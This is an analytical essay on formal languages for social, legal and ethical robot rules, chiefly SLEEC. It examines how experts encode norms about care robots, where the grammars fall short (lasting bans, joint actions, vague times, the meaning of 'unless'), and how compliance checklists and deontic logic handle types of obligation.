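Grounding links a name in a rule to something the system can detect or do. It can take a lot of work, and much of that work is normative. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* tries it for the curtain rule, which depends on whether the user is undressed. The user scores each kind of garment (0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, 1 for a dress, 0.8 for sleepwear, and 0.1 for socks or a hat) and sets a threshold for being dressed, here 0.8. A shirt and trousers total 0.9, so the user counts as dressed. In another example with slightly different scores, one sock and a hat total 0.23, so the user counts as undressed.

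The printed algorithm adds each distinct score only once, so a second sock rightly adds nothing. But if a user gave tops and trousers 0.5 each, only one 0.5 would count. The user would be "undressed" even when wearing both, and the robot would refuse to open the curtains, an error that no check on the rule itself would reveal.

"Highly distressed" is harder. The proposal combines age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate counts as fully "high" only above 180 beats a minute, which is about the usual maximum at that age. Whoever sets the range for "high" decides how upset an undressed person must be before the robot gives way, which is the ethical question the rule seemed to settle.

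A rule set must also specify how its names relate to one another. Suppose a device must both mute its notifications and send the user a warning when its battery is low. A person spots the conflict at once, but the checker misses it because it treats the two events as unrelated. Feng and colleagues had a language model propose relations between names for the nine systems. It proposed 103, and a majority of the non-technical reviewers accepted 53. Adding these exposed 13 more faults in the rules, including six conflicts that arise every time a rule applies.

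The factory robot's rules show that unpacking a name can improve a specification but can still leave a conflict undetected. The rules originally required the robot to `AccountHumanRandomness` while moving. When the writers repaired the rule set, they added an event for a person acting unpredictably. After this event, the robot must stop, ask permission, not move when it asks, and move away if a route is free. This is a far better specification than the original name, but it also seems to require the robot to keep still and move away at the same time. The software does not detect any conflict because `RobotMoving` and `MoveAwayFromHuman` are separate names.

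Rules about present capabilities also contain vague names, but anyone who builds the robot eventually has to define a word like "undressed". In a rule about an imagined capability, such a name can stay undefined for the whole study.

### The rule about disclosing information

Getir Yaman and colleagues print two of the rules that go beyond the dressing robot's abilities. One covers requests for information:

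```
when UserRequestInfo then ProvideInfo
  unless not informationAvailable
    then InformUserandReferToHumanCarer
  unless informationDisclosureNotPermitted
    then InformUserandReferToHumanCarer
```

The disclosure rule has a trigger, a response and two defeaters that lead to the same replacement response. Its structure is simpler than that of the curtain rule, whose defeaters lead to different responses with deadlines. The researchers classed their curtain rule as matching the robot's present abilities, so the structure of the disclosure rule tests nothing that the curtain rule had not already tested.

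The names require much more of the robot. It can already recognise speech and talk, so answering questions is a modest extension. But it has no way to determine whether it may disclose something, and the rule treats this as a true-or-false reading, like a smoke detector's. The answer depends on what the user wants to know, whom it concerns and what those people have agreed to. SLEEC events carry no values, so the same event occurs whether a user asks when to take their own pills or asks for a carer's home address. The lawyer or ethicist who wrote `informationDisclosureNotPermitted` indicated where a legal judgement is needed but did not make it.

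The response has a long name because a SLEEC response cannot contain "and", so the rule combines two actions into one event. The checker treats that event as unrelated to `InformUser`, so it would not detect a conflict with a rule that banned `InformUser`.

### The rule about clothing

The other rule concerns culturally appropriate dress:

```
when DressingStarted and dressPreferenceTypeA and genderTypeB
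  then DressinginClotingX
  unless userAdvices
  unless medicalEmergency
  unless clothingItemNotFound then InformUser
```

The rule's structure tests whether the writer can put exceptions in the right order, and the printed order looks wrong. The last defeater that holds wins, so a missing garment outranks a medical emergency. If the user collapses while the robot cannot find the garment, the rule requires the robot to tell them about the garment. Moving the missing-garment defeater to the front would fix this. The ordering of exceptions is useful to test, but rules about present abilities test it equally well.

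To use these names, somebody must have sorted cultures and people into types and decided which garment suits each combination, and the robot must know the user's types. The rule is the same whether the robot learned them by asking or guessed them from the user's appearance, which many people would find offensive.

SLEEC treats each name as indivisible, although the letters A, B and X look like variables. The writer seems to have wanted a general rule to dress people as their tradition prescribes. SLEEC needs a separate rule for each combination, so ten traditions and two gender types would take 20 rules, each with its own copy of the exceptions. The rule also lapses when the user advises otherwise, and it cannot refer to the garment that the user asks for instead.

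The rule was also probably not invented for the study. Townsend and colleagues had already published it in English in 2022, with the same letters and the exception for the user's advice. Their article also has a rule about telling the user when a garment is missing. Four of its eight authors later co-wrote the 2025 study.

### What imagined rules are good for

Both examples need features that SLEEC's grammar lacks, but the names they use hide this. The disclosure rule needs "and" in its response and an event that carries a value, while the clothing rule needs variables. The drone's spraying rule also has a joined name, `InformBystanderAndSprayWater`. None of the printed rules that match the models has a joined name. The selection is small, but it fits the case for asking experts to imagine new capabilities, because doing so led them to want things the grammar lacks. However, the freedom to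 coin names also let them avoid the gap, and the study counted the result as a success.

Imagined rules are also useful in design, because they show engineers which abilities a system needs. In the process that Townsend and colleagues propose, stakeholders first draw principles from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, and from law, professional codes and custom. They find a proxy for each principle, and roboticists list what the machine can do. The group then asks how each ability might affect each proxy, and can write a preliminary rule for each link it finds.

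The group used this process to write the curtain rule. It started with autonomy, moved to the user's instructions, then to voice recognition and control of the curtains, and finally to a rule that the robot opens the curtains when told. After drafting a rule, the group looks for concerns it raises. Concern for privacy led to an exception for when the user is undressed, and a further round led to an exception for distress. The group stops when another round would add no confidence.

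Townsend and colleagues say that nobody can write rules for abilities the agent lacks, such as facial recognition on a robot without it, but that the process may reveal a need for new abilities. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* follows much the same steps and also ties its rules to what the system can do. The 2025 study's open invitation to imagine therefore departs from the usual method.

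Calinescu and colleagues' process allows such feedback, because a team that runs into trouble at any of the five stages can return to an earlier one. An ability can create a normative problem, as a camera does for privacy, and a norm can require a new ability. If the team finds no stable combination of abilities and rules, it should abandon the project.

Their home-care robot was meant to help with cooking and respond to emergencies. To account for the user's welfare and autonomy, they added a mealtime signal, a way to notify the user, a check on whether the user is busy, and a way to postpone the reminder. Normative frameworks led to a check for assent before the robot calls for help after a fall, and a later review of the rules led to a check for whether the person can respond. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest that privacy law might lead stakeholders to ask for a `RemoveData` ability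 in a hospital triage robot.

All these abilities were added to SLEEC as new names, without changing the grammar. That is a good result for the robot's designers, but we learn almost nothing from it about the language's limits. Calinescu and colleagues complain that non-technical stakeholders often propose technically infeasible requirements. Such a rule is no use to an engineer, but it may be an excellent test of a grammar.

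### Helping people imagine

Value sensitive design, one of the traditions that Townsend and colleagues build on, has methods for thinking about future technology. A value scenario is a short story about a technology in widespread use over a long period. It includes people who don't use the technology but are affected by it, and covers harms as well as benefits. Envisioning Cards are a deck of prompts for design teams, grouped around stakeholders, time, values and how widely a technology spreads.

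Scenario-based methods were not made for testing grammars, but a scenario gives the expert a specific situation, which a bare request for new abilities does not. Suppose a daughter asks a care robot whether her father fell last night, and the father has asked it not to worry her. An expert can say in ordinary English what the robot should do. The answer will probably mention who is asking, whom the information concerns and what the robot has promised, so a single measure called `informationDisclosureNotPermitted` would clearly leave out most of it.

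There is little evidence on how prompts change the rules that people propose. In the closest study, Feng and colleagues had two pairs of experts write rules for a lung-disease app and a robot for people with dementia.

| Writers | System | Support | Rules | Events and measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher, psychologist | App | None | 19 | 40 |
| Lawyer, doctor | Robot | Guided process | 57 | 83 |
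| Lawyer, doctor | App | Guided process and software checks | 28 | 55 |
| Philosopher, psychologist | Robot | Guided process and software checks | 26 | 52 |

The guided pair wrote three times as many rules as the unguided pair, but they were different people working on a different system. Their 57 rules also had 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies, so many of them added little variety. Feng and colleagues did not compare the structure of the rules, which is what matters for expressivity. The 2025 study can't provide that comparison either, because it encouraged all five experts to imagine and had no comparison group.

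### Telling a harder rule from a longer vocabulary

A researcher can test an imagined rule in four steps:

1. Replace every name with a neutral letter, so that only the rule's skeleton remains.
2. Compare the skeleton with those of rules about present abilities.
3. Ask the author to explain each imagined name until an observer with a recording and the relevant records could say whether it applied, without making a fresh moral or legal judgement.
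4. Write that explanation in the language and compare the skeletons again.

If neither comparison shows anything new, the rule only adds vocabulary. If the explanation needs a construct that the language lacks, or can be written only with extensive copying, the rule tests the limits of what the language can express. An author who cannot explain a name has not yet written a normative requirement, so the rule should not count for or against the language.

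| Rule | Skeleton as written | After explaining the names | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mealtime reminder | Familiar | Little to add | Vocabulary only |
| Factory robot and unpredictable people | Familiar | Several ordinary rules | Vocabulary only, but a much clearer norm |
| Disclosure | Familiar | Needs the content of the request and two joint actions | Stretches SLEEC |
| Clothing | Familiar, with a longer chain of exceptions | Needs variables for tradition, gender and garment | Stretches SLEEC |

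The explanations for the disclosure and clothing rules are reconstructed from the printed names, and the rules' authors might have meant something narrower. A lawyer who had only two kinds of information in mind could declare a separate request event for each, and SLEEC could then express the rule without difficulty. The third step therefore has to involve the rule's author, preferably while they still remember what they meant.

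## When experts change a rule to fit the language, what is lost?

The experts who tried out SLEEC for Getir Yaman and colleagues changed some of their rules because the language doesn't support open-ended bans, "and" in a response, or vague times. The study doesn't include their original rules, but one can take a plausible rule of each kind, encode it as closely as SLEEC allows, and look for a situation in which the rule and its encoding require the robot to do different things.

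### Bans that should last

Suppose an expert wants a rule that once a user withdraws consent to filming, a care robot must not film them until they consent again. SLEEC requires a time limit on every ban, so the nearest encoding must include one.

```
when ConsentWithdrawn then not CameraStarted within 30 days
```

On day 31, the robot is allowed to film the user even if they have not consented again. If the user does consent again on day 2, for a video call with a doctor, the ban still lasts another four weeks. A defeater can't lift the ban, because the robot checks a defeater's condition only when the rule is triggered.

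Long bans also overload the software, which counts time in one-second ticks, so a 30-day ban lasts about 2.6 million ticks. When the researchers made every deadline in their 21 dressing-robot rules eight times longer, the search for redundant rules failed to finish in six hours, even though none of the original deadlines they published was longer than two minutes.

A cunning writer might get a lasting ban by making the forbidden event its own trigger:

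```
when CameraStarted and not filmingConsent
  then not CameraStarted within 1 seconds
```

Whether this works depends on whose account of SLEEC one uses. Feng and colleagues give the language a second formal meaning, based on first-order logic, in which a ban includes the instant that triggers it. Any filming without consent then breaks the rule, however long ago the user withdrew consent, which is what the expert wanted. But their checker would report the rule as faulty, because no agent can trigger it without breaking it. Under Getir Yaman and colleagues' meaning, the ban starts just after the trigger, so the robot may start the camera and only has to avoid starting it again in the next second.

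*SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) offers a better repair by adding SLEEC rules to FRET, a tool engineers use to manage requirements for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. A response can now have a timing such as "always", "never", "until" or "for", and a rule can have a scope that limits it to certain modes of the system. The rule "Do not film until the user consents" can be written unchanged, and it gives the right answer on both day 2 and day 31.

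But SLEECinFRET has no counterpart to `otherwise`. The rule that a firefighting drone must sound its alarm within two seconds, otherwise fly home, therefore loses its fallback, which is a simple contrary-to-duty obligation. Neither tool lets an expert express both a lasting ban and a fallback.

### Two actions in one response

In the original English curtain rule, a robot facing an undressed user keeps the curtains closed and tells the user why. Leaving distress aside, a writer can split this into separate SLEEC rules:

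```
Open   when CurtainsRequested then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds
         unless userUndressed
Tell   when CurtainsRequested and userUndressed
         then UserToldWhy within 30 seconds
Closed when CurtainsRequested and userUndressed
         then not CurtainsOpened within 10 minutes
```

Suppose the user puts on a robe and asks again after two minutes. Under the English rule, the robot should open the curtains. `Open` now requires that within a minute, while `Closed` still forbids it for another eight minutes. Shortening the ban to ten seconds removes this conflict, but the robot may then open the curtains in the eleventh second, while the user is still undressed. No fixed duration works because the ban should end when the user is dressed, so working around the missing "and" requires the "until" that the language also lacks.

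Splitting a response can also lose the order of the actions. The drone rule with the joined event `InformBystanderAndSprayWater` presumably means that the drone should warn people before it sprays. Two separate rules with a 45-second deadline allow it to spray first and warn afterwards. The writer could instead make the warning trigger the spraying, but then the drone has to spray every time it warns anyone for any reason.

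In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) translate such rules into ordinary propositional logic, where a response can be any combination of obligations. They write the robot's response to an undressed user as *n* ∧ *s*, where *n* is the obligation not to open the curtains and *s* is the obligation to explain. They also prove that allowing responses to combine several obligations makes it no harder, in the worst case, to work out what a set of rules requires.

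This restores the "and" but loses the deadlines, because their logic cannot represent time. It also treats *n* and *o*, the obligation to open the curtains, as unrelated letters. A rule set that contains both obligations therefore counts as consistent unless somebody adds that the two exclude each other.

### "In a few minutes"

When the user asks for privacy, the robot should leave and come back in a few minutes. The obvious encoding is `when PrivacyRequested then UserChecked within 5 minutes`, but a robot that comes back after two seconds satisfies this rule, because `within` sets only a latest time. "In a few minutes" also implies an earliest time.

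The writer can restore the earliest time by adding a rule that bans the check for two minutes. The remaining difference is that the encoded time limits are exact. A robot that returns after five minutes and one second breaks the encoded rule, though nobody who said "a few minutes" would mind.

A more serious difference is that "a few minutes" depends on what the user is doing. SLEEC lets the writer declare a constant, say `FEW_MINUTES`, and let someone closer to the user set its value when the robot is installed. But the wait is still the same for a phone call and a nap. Defeaters can vary a deadline in steps. One of the dressing robot's rules approximates "hurry up if it's cold" fairly well by allowing two minutes to finish dressing someone, 90 seconds if the room is below 19 degrees and 60 seconds if it is below 17.

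*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* replaces sharp categories with degrees between 0 and 1, but only in conditions, such as "highly distressed". The action is still yes or no, and there are no deadlines, although degrees seem suited to vague times.

The treatment of distress does show what would probably happen to a vague time. The method sorts age and the three vital signs into three overlapping levels each, which makes 81 combinations. Somebody has to assign each combination a level of distress *Dᵢ*, which is low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8). The weight *wᵢ* of a combination is the degree to which its worst-fitting reading matches, and the user's distress is the weighted average:

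D* = Σ *Dᵢwᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

The robot opens the curtains for an undressed user if D* is above 0.6. In the worked example, D* is 0.635. If only medium and high combinations have any weight, 55% of it is on medium and 45% on high. The robot therefore exposes a user whose readings fit "medium" slightly better than "high". One can defend that, but whoever picked 0.6 made a choice about privacy. A fuzzy version of "a few minutes" would also need a cut-off, since the robot has to knock at some moment.

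### What "unless" means

When a rule runs into one of the three limits, the software rejects it and the writer has to deal with the problem. A problem is harder to notice when the software accepts the rule but the rule doesn't mean what the writer intended. "Unless" is a common source of such rules, because researchers who work on SLEEC disagree about how to read a chain of "unless" clauses.

Take again the dressing robot's rule about falls, which is meant to ensure a call if the user assents or there is an emergency:

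```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
  unless not assentToSupportCalls
  unless emergency
```

For Getir Yaman and colleagues, the last defeater that holds decides the outcome. For Troquard and colleagues, a later "unless" is an exception to the exception before it, so it matters only if the earlier one also holds. The disagreement is about where the brackets go:

- Getir Yaman and colleagues: (call, unless no assent), unless emergency
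- Troquard and colleagues: call, unless (no assent, unless emergency)

Troquard and colleagues mention the other bracketing in a footnote as a possible alternative. Calinescu and colleagues, who use the same language as Getir Yaman and colleagues, write that the "outermost" condition decides. They presumably mean the last condition, but with Troquard and colleagues' brackets the outermost exception is the first one.

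*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* replaces "unless" with "if, else if, else" to avoid such confusion. Its version of the curtain rule agrees with Troquard and colleagues. But its general template turns "when *c₀* then *a₀* unless *c₁* in which case *a₁*" into "if *c₀* then *a₀*, else if *c₁* then *a₁*". Read literally, this template has the robot consider the exception only when the trigger has not occurred, so no exception ever stops the default action. The curtain example avoids this by replacing each exception with its opposite ("undressed" becomes "dressed"), which the template does not do.

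| After a fall | What the rule is for | Getir Yaman and colleagues | Troquard and colleagues | Fuzzy template, taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assent, no emergency | Call | Must call | Must call | Must call |
| No assent, no emergency | Don't call | No duty | No duty | Must call |
| Assent, emergency | Call | No duty | Must call | Must call |
| No assent, emergency | Call | No duty | No duty | Must call |

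No reading matches the purpose in all four situations. Adding a response to the last defeater, so that an emergency requires a call, corrects the two emergency rows under both bracketed readings.

The row without assent or emergency would still be wrong. People who say "call for support unless the user objects" normally mean that the robot should not call if the user objects. Troquard and colleagues argue that listeners infer this prohibition and that it isn't part of the sentence's meaning, because one can add "and if the user objects, it depends" without contradicting oneself. The formal languages follow the strict meaning. A defeater without a response only switches the rule off, so a robot that calls for support over the user's objection does not violate the rule.

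SLEEC's grammar lets a writer specify the nesting they want by putting a response and its own defeaters in curly brackets. But a writer who doesn't know about the problem will probably read the rule in whichever way makes sense.

### The person who cannot answer

Calinescu and colleagues describe a more dangerous case in their home-care robot's rule about falls. The robot must call the emergency services within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but if the measure `humanAssents` is false, a defeater forbids the call for four minutes instead.

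The rule is meant to respect people who fall over and don't want a fuss. Suppose someone falls and loses consciousness. The robot detects a person on the floor and checks for assent, but the person can't speak to give it. The defeater therefore applies, and the robot is forbidden to call for four minutes. The ban and the rule then both end, and the rule never requires the robot to call.

The problem lies in `humanAssents`, not in the grammar or the order of exceptions. It has only two values, so an unconscious person's silence gets the same value as a refusal. Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by adding a measure, `userResponsive`, so that the ban applies only when the person can answer and does not assent. The robot then needs a way to tell whether the person can answer, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

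### Checking rules against purposes and concerns

Software can help to expose such errors if somebody tells it what the rules are for. Feng and colleagues add a kind of statement called a fact, which describes something that happens. A fact can describe a purpose *p*, which the rules must leave possible, or a concern *c*. Write L(R) for all courses of events that obey the rule set R, and L(*p*) and L(*c*) for those in which the purpose or the concern comes about. Then:

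- R is over-restrictive for *p* if L(R) ∩ L(*p*) = ∅.
- R is insufficient for *c* if L(R) ∩ L(*c*) ≠ ∅.

In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a robot is meant to stay with a fallen user for at least half an hour. Two harmless-looking rules require it to call for support within 10 minutes of the fall and to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. A robot that follows both rules must leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so the rules are over-restrictive, although they don't conflict with each other.

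Calinescu and colleagues also classify the rule about the person on the floor as over-restrictive, because no robot that obeys it can call for help in time for someone unresponsive. But the software would not detect this on its own. Suppose the purpose is to call for help within four minutes when a person is on the floor and unresponsive. The check succeeds if it finds one course of events in which the robot obeys and achieves the purpose. It can combine the measures in any way, so it would find one in which the unresponsive person assents. The rule fails the check only after somebody adds that unresponsive people can't assent, and anyone who thinks to add that has already seen the problem.

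The check for insufficiency does better in this case. The concern would be:

```
exists HumanOnFloor and not userResponsive
  while not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

The software now looks for a single bad course of events, and it immediately finds one in which there is no response, no assent and no call, yet every rule is obeyed. With the repaired rule, it finds none. It therefore seems wise to state the same worry both as something that must stay possible and as something that must not happen.

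The check also reveals what "unless" strictly means. Feng and colleagues apply it to a rule requiring the robot to open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. The software shows that the robot would not break this rule by opening the curtains moments after an undressed user asks.

But people also have to write the concern correctly. The formula that Feng and colleagues print for this privacy concern describes a request from a user who is *not* undressed, and it doesn't mention the curtains opening. This is surely a slip in the paper, since the surrounding discussion makes sense only if the user is undressed. A checker that ran the printed formula would have checked for the wrong concern, with no sign that anything was wrong.

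SLEECinFRET has no check for insufficiency yet. An expert who switches to it to express lasting bans therefore loses the check most likely to reveal what happens to the person on the floor.

### Repairs that satisfy the software

Revising a rule to pass a check can change what it requires. To resolve the conflict between the fall and smoke alarm rules, Calinescu and colleagues also shortened the ban from four minutes to one.

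The cut was made to handle the rare fall that coincides with a fire, but it applies to every refusal. When a conscious person says no, the robot may now call anyway after one minute, so a rule meant to protect autonomy does so for only a quarter of the original time.

Adding "and there is no smoke" to the exception would not be enough either, because the robot reads its measures when it finds the person, and the fire may start a minute later. The right rule is a ban that holds until the smoke alarm sounds, and SLEEC again lacks that kind of ban.

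The same paper then explains in English that, under the repaired rule, the finished robot may not call unless the person assents, except when something more urgent applies, such as a smoke alarm. This explanation omits the condition about responsiveness, so an engineer who worked from it would bring back the original fault. It also gives the smoke alarm a priority that the SLEEC rule doesn't contain, though everyone may well have wanted that priority.

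Mirani and colleagues' demonstration has a similar problem. A nursing home has a general rule that the robot has no obligation to open a window in freezing weather. A SLEEC rule adds that if the user asks, the robot must open the window, unless the user is undressed, in which case it must not. FRET checks whether some robot could obey the rules whatever the users do and whatever the weather is. The rules fail this check, which is stricter than checking that they can all hold at once. If a dressed user asks on a freezing day, the robot both has and doesn't have an obligation to open the window.

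As a quick fix, Mirani and colleagues make the SLEEC rule begin "if the user asks and it is not freezing", and FRET then accepts the rules. But the new condition also applies to the exception about undressed users, so on freezing days the robot is no longer obliged to keep the window closed for their privacy. Mirani and colleagues stress that having no obligation to open a window differs from having an obligation not to open it. By that distinction, the robot may now open the window on a freezing day while the user is undressed. A separate rule for undressed users would have avoided this.

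### How well people read formal rules

Researchers who know these languages well wrote all of these examples. This is consistent with experimental evidence suggesting that expertise gives limited protection.

Greenman and colleagues began their study of linear temporal logic after two of them heard a roboticist explain it incorrectly in a talk without the speaker or the audience noticing. The students and researchers in their surveys made similar errors.

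One student question is whether the formula "Red" is true of a sequence in which green and blue lights are on at the start and a red light also comes on in the next state. The formula is false, because without a temporal operator it describes only the first state. A reader could easily take it to mean that the red light comes on at some point or stays on.

The interviews, in which students reasoned aloud, supported the view that many of the errors came from real misconceptions about the language rather than carelessness, which can't be determined from wrong answers alone. Someone who misreads a rule through carelessness may catch the mistake on a second reading, but someone with a misconception will misread it again and approve it.

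Greenman and colleagues tested people who had studied LTL. *STL* (2023) included participants with no training in formal methods, who are closer to the lawyers and ethicists that SLEEC is for. Participants judged whether formal specifications would keep a system safe and still let it achieve something. The experiment did not support the common belief that people can understand temporal-logic specifications without further help. Experts in formal methods overestimated how well they understood the specifications.

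SLEEC looks much more like English than temporal logic does, so people may read it more accurately. They may also read it less carefully, since words such as "unless" seem to need no explanation. Getir Yaman and colleagues' experts found the language intuitive, but this is weak evidence that they understood their own rules if experts can be confident and wrong.

The closest work to a reading experiment with SLEEC is a small test by Kolyakov and colleagues. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each used an old and a new version of the software's explanations to understand and resolve faults in rule sets. All four were faster with the new version, which leaves out irrelevant readings and, when the rules fail to prevent a concern, lists the rules that mention the same events as the concern. The list helped when it had three rules but was less useful when it had nine.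 Kolyakov and colleagues measured time but did not check whether the repaired rules expressed what the participants wanted.

### Clarification or loss?

Defenders of formal languages can reply that the experts' rules needed changing anyway. A robot told to come back "in a few minutes" has to come back at a definite time, and if the ethicist doesn't choose that time, a programmer will. Formalizing the rule about falls helps because whoever defines `humanAssents` for a person lying on the floor has to distinguish silence from refusal, a difference that "respect the user's wishes" would have hidden.

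This is a good argument for precision, but it applies to only one of the three SLEEC limits. "Do not film until the user consents" is already precise, and so is "keep the curtains closed and tell the user why". If the expert has to write the first rule as a 30-day ban to fit the grammar, the result is a different rule that is no clearer than the one they wanted.

One can tell a clarification from a loss by finding the situations where the original rule and its encoding disagree, and finding out what the rule's author had already decided about them. If the author had no view, the change is a clarification. Someone who said "a few minutes" has probably never considered whether five minutes and one second is too late. If the author had a view and the encoded rule contradicts it, something has been lost, even if the author agreed to the change so that the software would accept the rule.

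A third possibility is that the author changes their mind after considering the situation. An expert who thought that only explicit assent should permit a call might drop that view on hearing about the unconscious person. The rule has then improved because of the example, not because of the grammar.

Authors may find it hard to say which of these happened, especially after a long session with the tool. It is more practical to ask them whether they would keep the new version if the language allowed the old one. Most people would probably keep `userResponsive` and the five-minute deadline, but far fewer would keep the 30-day ban or the one-minute limit on respecting a refusal.

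Getir Yaman and colleagues describe the limit on bans, one of the three, as the main constraint that came up. They worry about permanently disabling an ability, which is a fair concern if a rule is careless. But experts sometimes want to disable an ability permanently, and more often they want a ban that ends when something happens, which would leave the ability intact.

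## Which kinds of norm do rule languages leave out, and why?

In a checklist evaluation, a researcher lists the types of norm that a language ought to handle, tries to write an example of each, and marks each type as supported, partly supported or unsupported. This requires neither experts nor a robot. The method is common in research on business compliance, where software checks a company's procedures against regulations and contracts. It can reveal gaps long before a lawyer runs into them, but only for the types of norm on the list.

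### Types of obligation

In 2014 Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn published a classification of obligations that several later comparisons use. It sorts obligations by how long they hold and by what happens after someone breaks them. *A Comparative Study of Compliance Management Frameworks* (2022) restates the classification and also separates two kinds of permission. Weak permission is the mere absence of a ban, while strong permission exists only where the rules grant it explicitly. With SLEEC as the language under test, the checklist comes out roughly like this:

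| Type | Plain example | Can SLEEC state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement (do it at least once in the period) | Call support within a minute of a fall | Yes |
| Preemptive achievement (doing it early counts) | Show a passport at check-in, unless you showed it when booking | Partly |
| Maintenance (keep it true throughout) | Keep the bedroom above 18 degrees all night | Partly |
| Punctual (do it at one particular moment) | Chime at noon | Yes, if an event marks noon |
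| Perdurant (still in force after a violation) | Return the library book even though it is overdue | Partly |
| Compensation (make up for a violation) | Pay a fine if the book is late | Yes, with `otherwise` |
| Weak permission | Hum while working, since no rule forbids it | Yes, by default |
| Strong permission | A rule that says the drone may film during a fire | No |

Each "partly" stands for a different workaround. For the passport, an engineer has to supply a measure that records what the guest did when booking. For the bedroom, the writer can forbid the robot from switching off the heating, or make it respond when the room gets cold, but the room may then be cold for a while without any breach. For the library book, the writer has to repeat the duty in a new `otherwise` for every deadline the borrower might miss.

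The types are also harder to apply than they look. *Evaluation of Compliance Rule Languages for Modelling Regulatory Compliance Requirements* uses monthly rent as an example of a maintenance obligation, which someone must meet continually. But a tenant who has paid this month's rent has nothing more to do until next month, so rent looks more like a series of achievement obligations. The 2022 comparison uses rent as an example of a deadline. Two people could therefore use the same checklist on the same language and give it different marks.

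The 2022 comparison also suggests why so many languages leave out strong permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so a program that looks for violations can use permissions only to help determine which other norms apply.

### What the compliance languages could not state

Hashmi and Governatori (2018), in *Norms modeling constructs of business process compliance management frameworks*, examined the constructs that existing frameworks offer for each type of norm. They found that no framework could represent and reason about all of these types, and called the picture "somewhat bleak".

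A test with concrete rules found fewer gaps. *Evaluation of Compliance Rule Languages for Modelling Regulatory Compliance Requirements* took nine requirements from a process in the finance industry and tried to write each one in seven languages. Four (CRL, DMQL, eCRG and PCL) can express all nine. BPMN-Q and Declare cannot express the fifth and sixth, which appear to concern who carries out a task. Rules in both languages can describe tasks and their order, but not who does them.

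PENELOPE, a language for obligations and permissions, failed on the sixth and eighth requirements. Declare expresses the eighth with a template called "responded existence", in which one task happening means another must happen before or after it. This resembles a preemptive obligation. In PENELOPE, an obligation is a condition that an event triggers, which may be why it is hard to count an earlier action as fulfilling it.

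All seven languages could state the ninth requirement, which seems to be the one with a compensation. But some of them needed far more notation for it than others. The researchers measured this with the Halstead metrics, which come from software engineering. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of different operators and operands in a rule, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ the number of times the rule uses them in total. Then:

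- Volume: V = (*N*₁ + *N*₂) × log₂(*n*₁ + *n*₂)
- Difficulty: D = (*n*₁ / 2) × (*N*₂ / *n*₂)
- Effort: E = D × V

| Language | Effort for the ninth requirement |
|---|---|
| PCL | 12 and 17 (two rules) |
| Declare | 94 |
| CRL | 125 |
| DMQL | 208 |
| BPMN-Q | 282 |
| PENELOPE | 454 |
| eCRG | 3,231 |

A plain checklist would give all seven the same tick. The figures probably overstate the practical gap between PCL and eCRG, because eCRG is a diagram language in which every arrow adds to the count, while a PCL rule can express a whole condition in one symbol. Someone who has to draw the eCRG version might still reasonably dispute its tick.

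### Chisholm's puzzle

Compliance research usually deals with broken obligations by adding a further obligation. *Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen) treats a regulation as a primary obligation followed by a chain of compensations: pay within 30 days; failing that, pay with interest; failing that, return the goods. The 2022 comparison describes such a chain as equivalent to a contrary-to-duty obligation, an obligation that arises when someone breaks another. A puzzle published by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in 1963 suggests that the two are different.

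Chisholm's example was about a man whose neighbours need help. With a care robot it becomes:

1. The robot ought to go to a resident who rings.
2. It ought to be that, if the robot goes, it tells the resident that it is coming.
3. If the robot does not go, it ought not to tell the resident that it is coming.
4. The robot does not go.

These four statements are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. A good formal language should preserve both properties. Standard deontic logic, the classic logic of obligation, writes O for "it ought to be that". With *g* for going and *t* for telling, the statements become:

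1. O *g*
2. O(*g* → *t*)
3. ¬*g* → O ¬*t*
4. ¬*g*

The first two lines imply O *t*, since the robot ought to go and ought to tell if it goes. The last two imply O ¬*t*. Standard deontic logic does not allow both, so a sensible set of instructions turns into a contradiction.

Changing the translation removes the contradiction but makes one of the four instructions redundant. If line 2 becomes *g* → O *t*, it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false first half is true. If line 3 becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it follows from line 1 for much the same reason. Many later logics avoid this by making "ought, given that" a single operator, so that what the robot ought to do given that it stays away can differ from what it ought to do in the ideal case.

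SLEEC would get a tick for contrary-to-duty obligations on most checklists, because `otherwise` says what to do after a missed deadline. The obvious encoding of lines 1 and 3 is:

```
when ResidentRings then ResidentVisited within 10 minutes
  otherwise not VisitAnnounced within 60 minutes
```

In the first-order reading of SLEEC that Feng and colleagues use, the ban starts only when the ten minutes are up. The robot may announce a visit at once, never come, and then keep quiet for an hour without breaking the rule. In the reading that Getir Yaman and colleagues use, the announcement is one of the rule's events, so the robot may not make it while the visit is still due. A robot on its way therefore cannot tell the resident, which contradicts line 2.

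Both versions fail because `otherwise` applies only after a failure, and the announcement comes before anyone can tell whether the robot will turn up. Keeping quiet is also not compensation. A fine partly makes up for a late book, but silence does not make up for leaving a resident alone and only avoids making things worse. A language can therefore express compensation without being able to express contrary-to-duty obligations, so the two need separate rows.

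### The dispute over temporal logic

The exchange between Governatori and Alechina and colleagues about linear temporal logic (LTL) was partly a disagreement about what a row in a checklist asks. Most of the classification is about time, which LTL handles well. Let *r* be the event that triggers an obligation, *p* what it requires, *d* its deadline and *c* a compensation. G means "always", F means "eventually", and U and W both mean "until", except that W also allows the first condition to hold for ever. If deadlines always arrive, three of the types become:

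- Achievement: G(*r* → (¬*d* U *p*))
- Maintenance: G(*r* → (*p* W *d*))
- Achievement with compensation: G(*r* → ((¬*d* U *p*) ∨ F(*d* ∧ F *c*)))

The third formula is true whether someone pays on time or pays late with interest. To tell these cases apart, one also has to check the first formula, much as Alechina and colleagues needed separate formulas for the privacy act.

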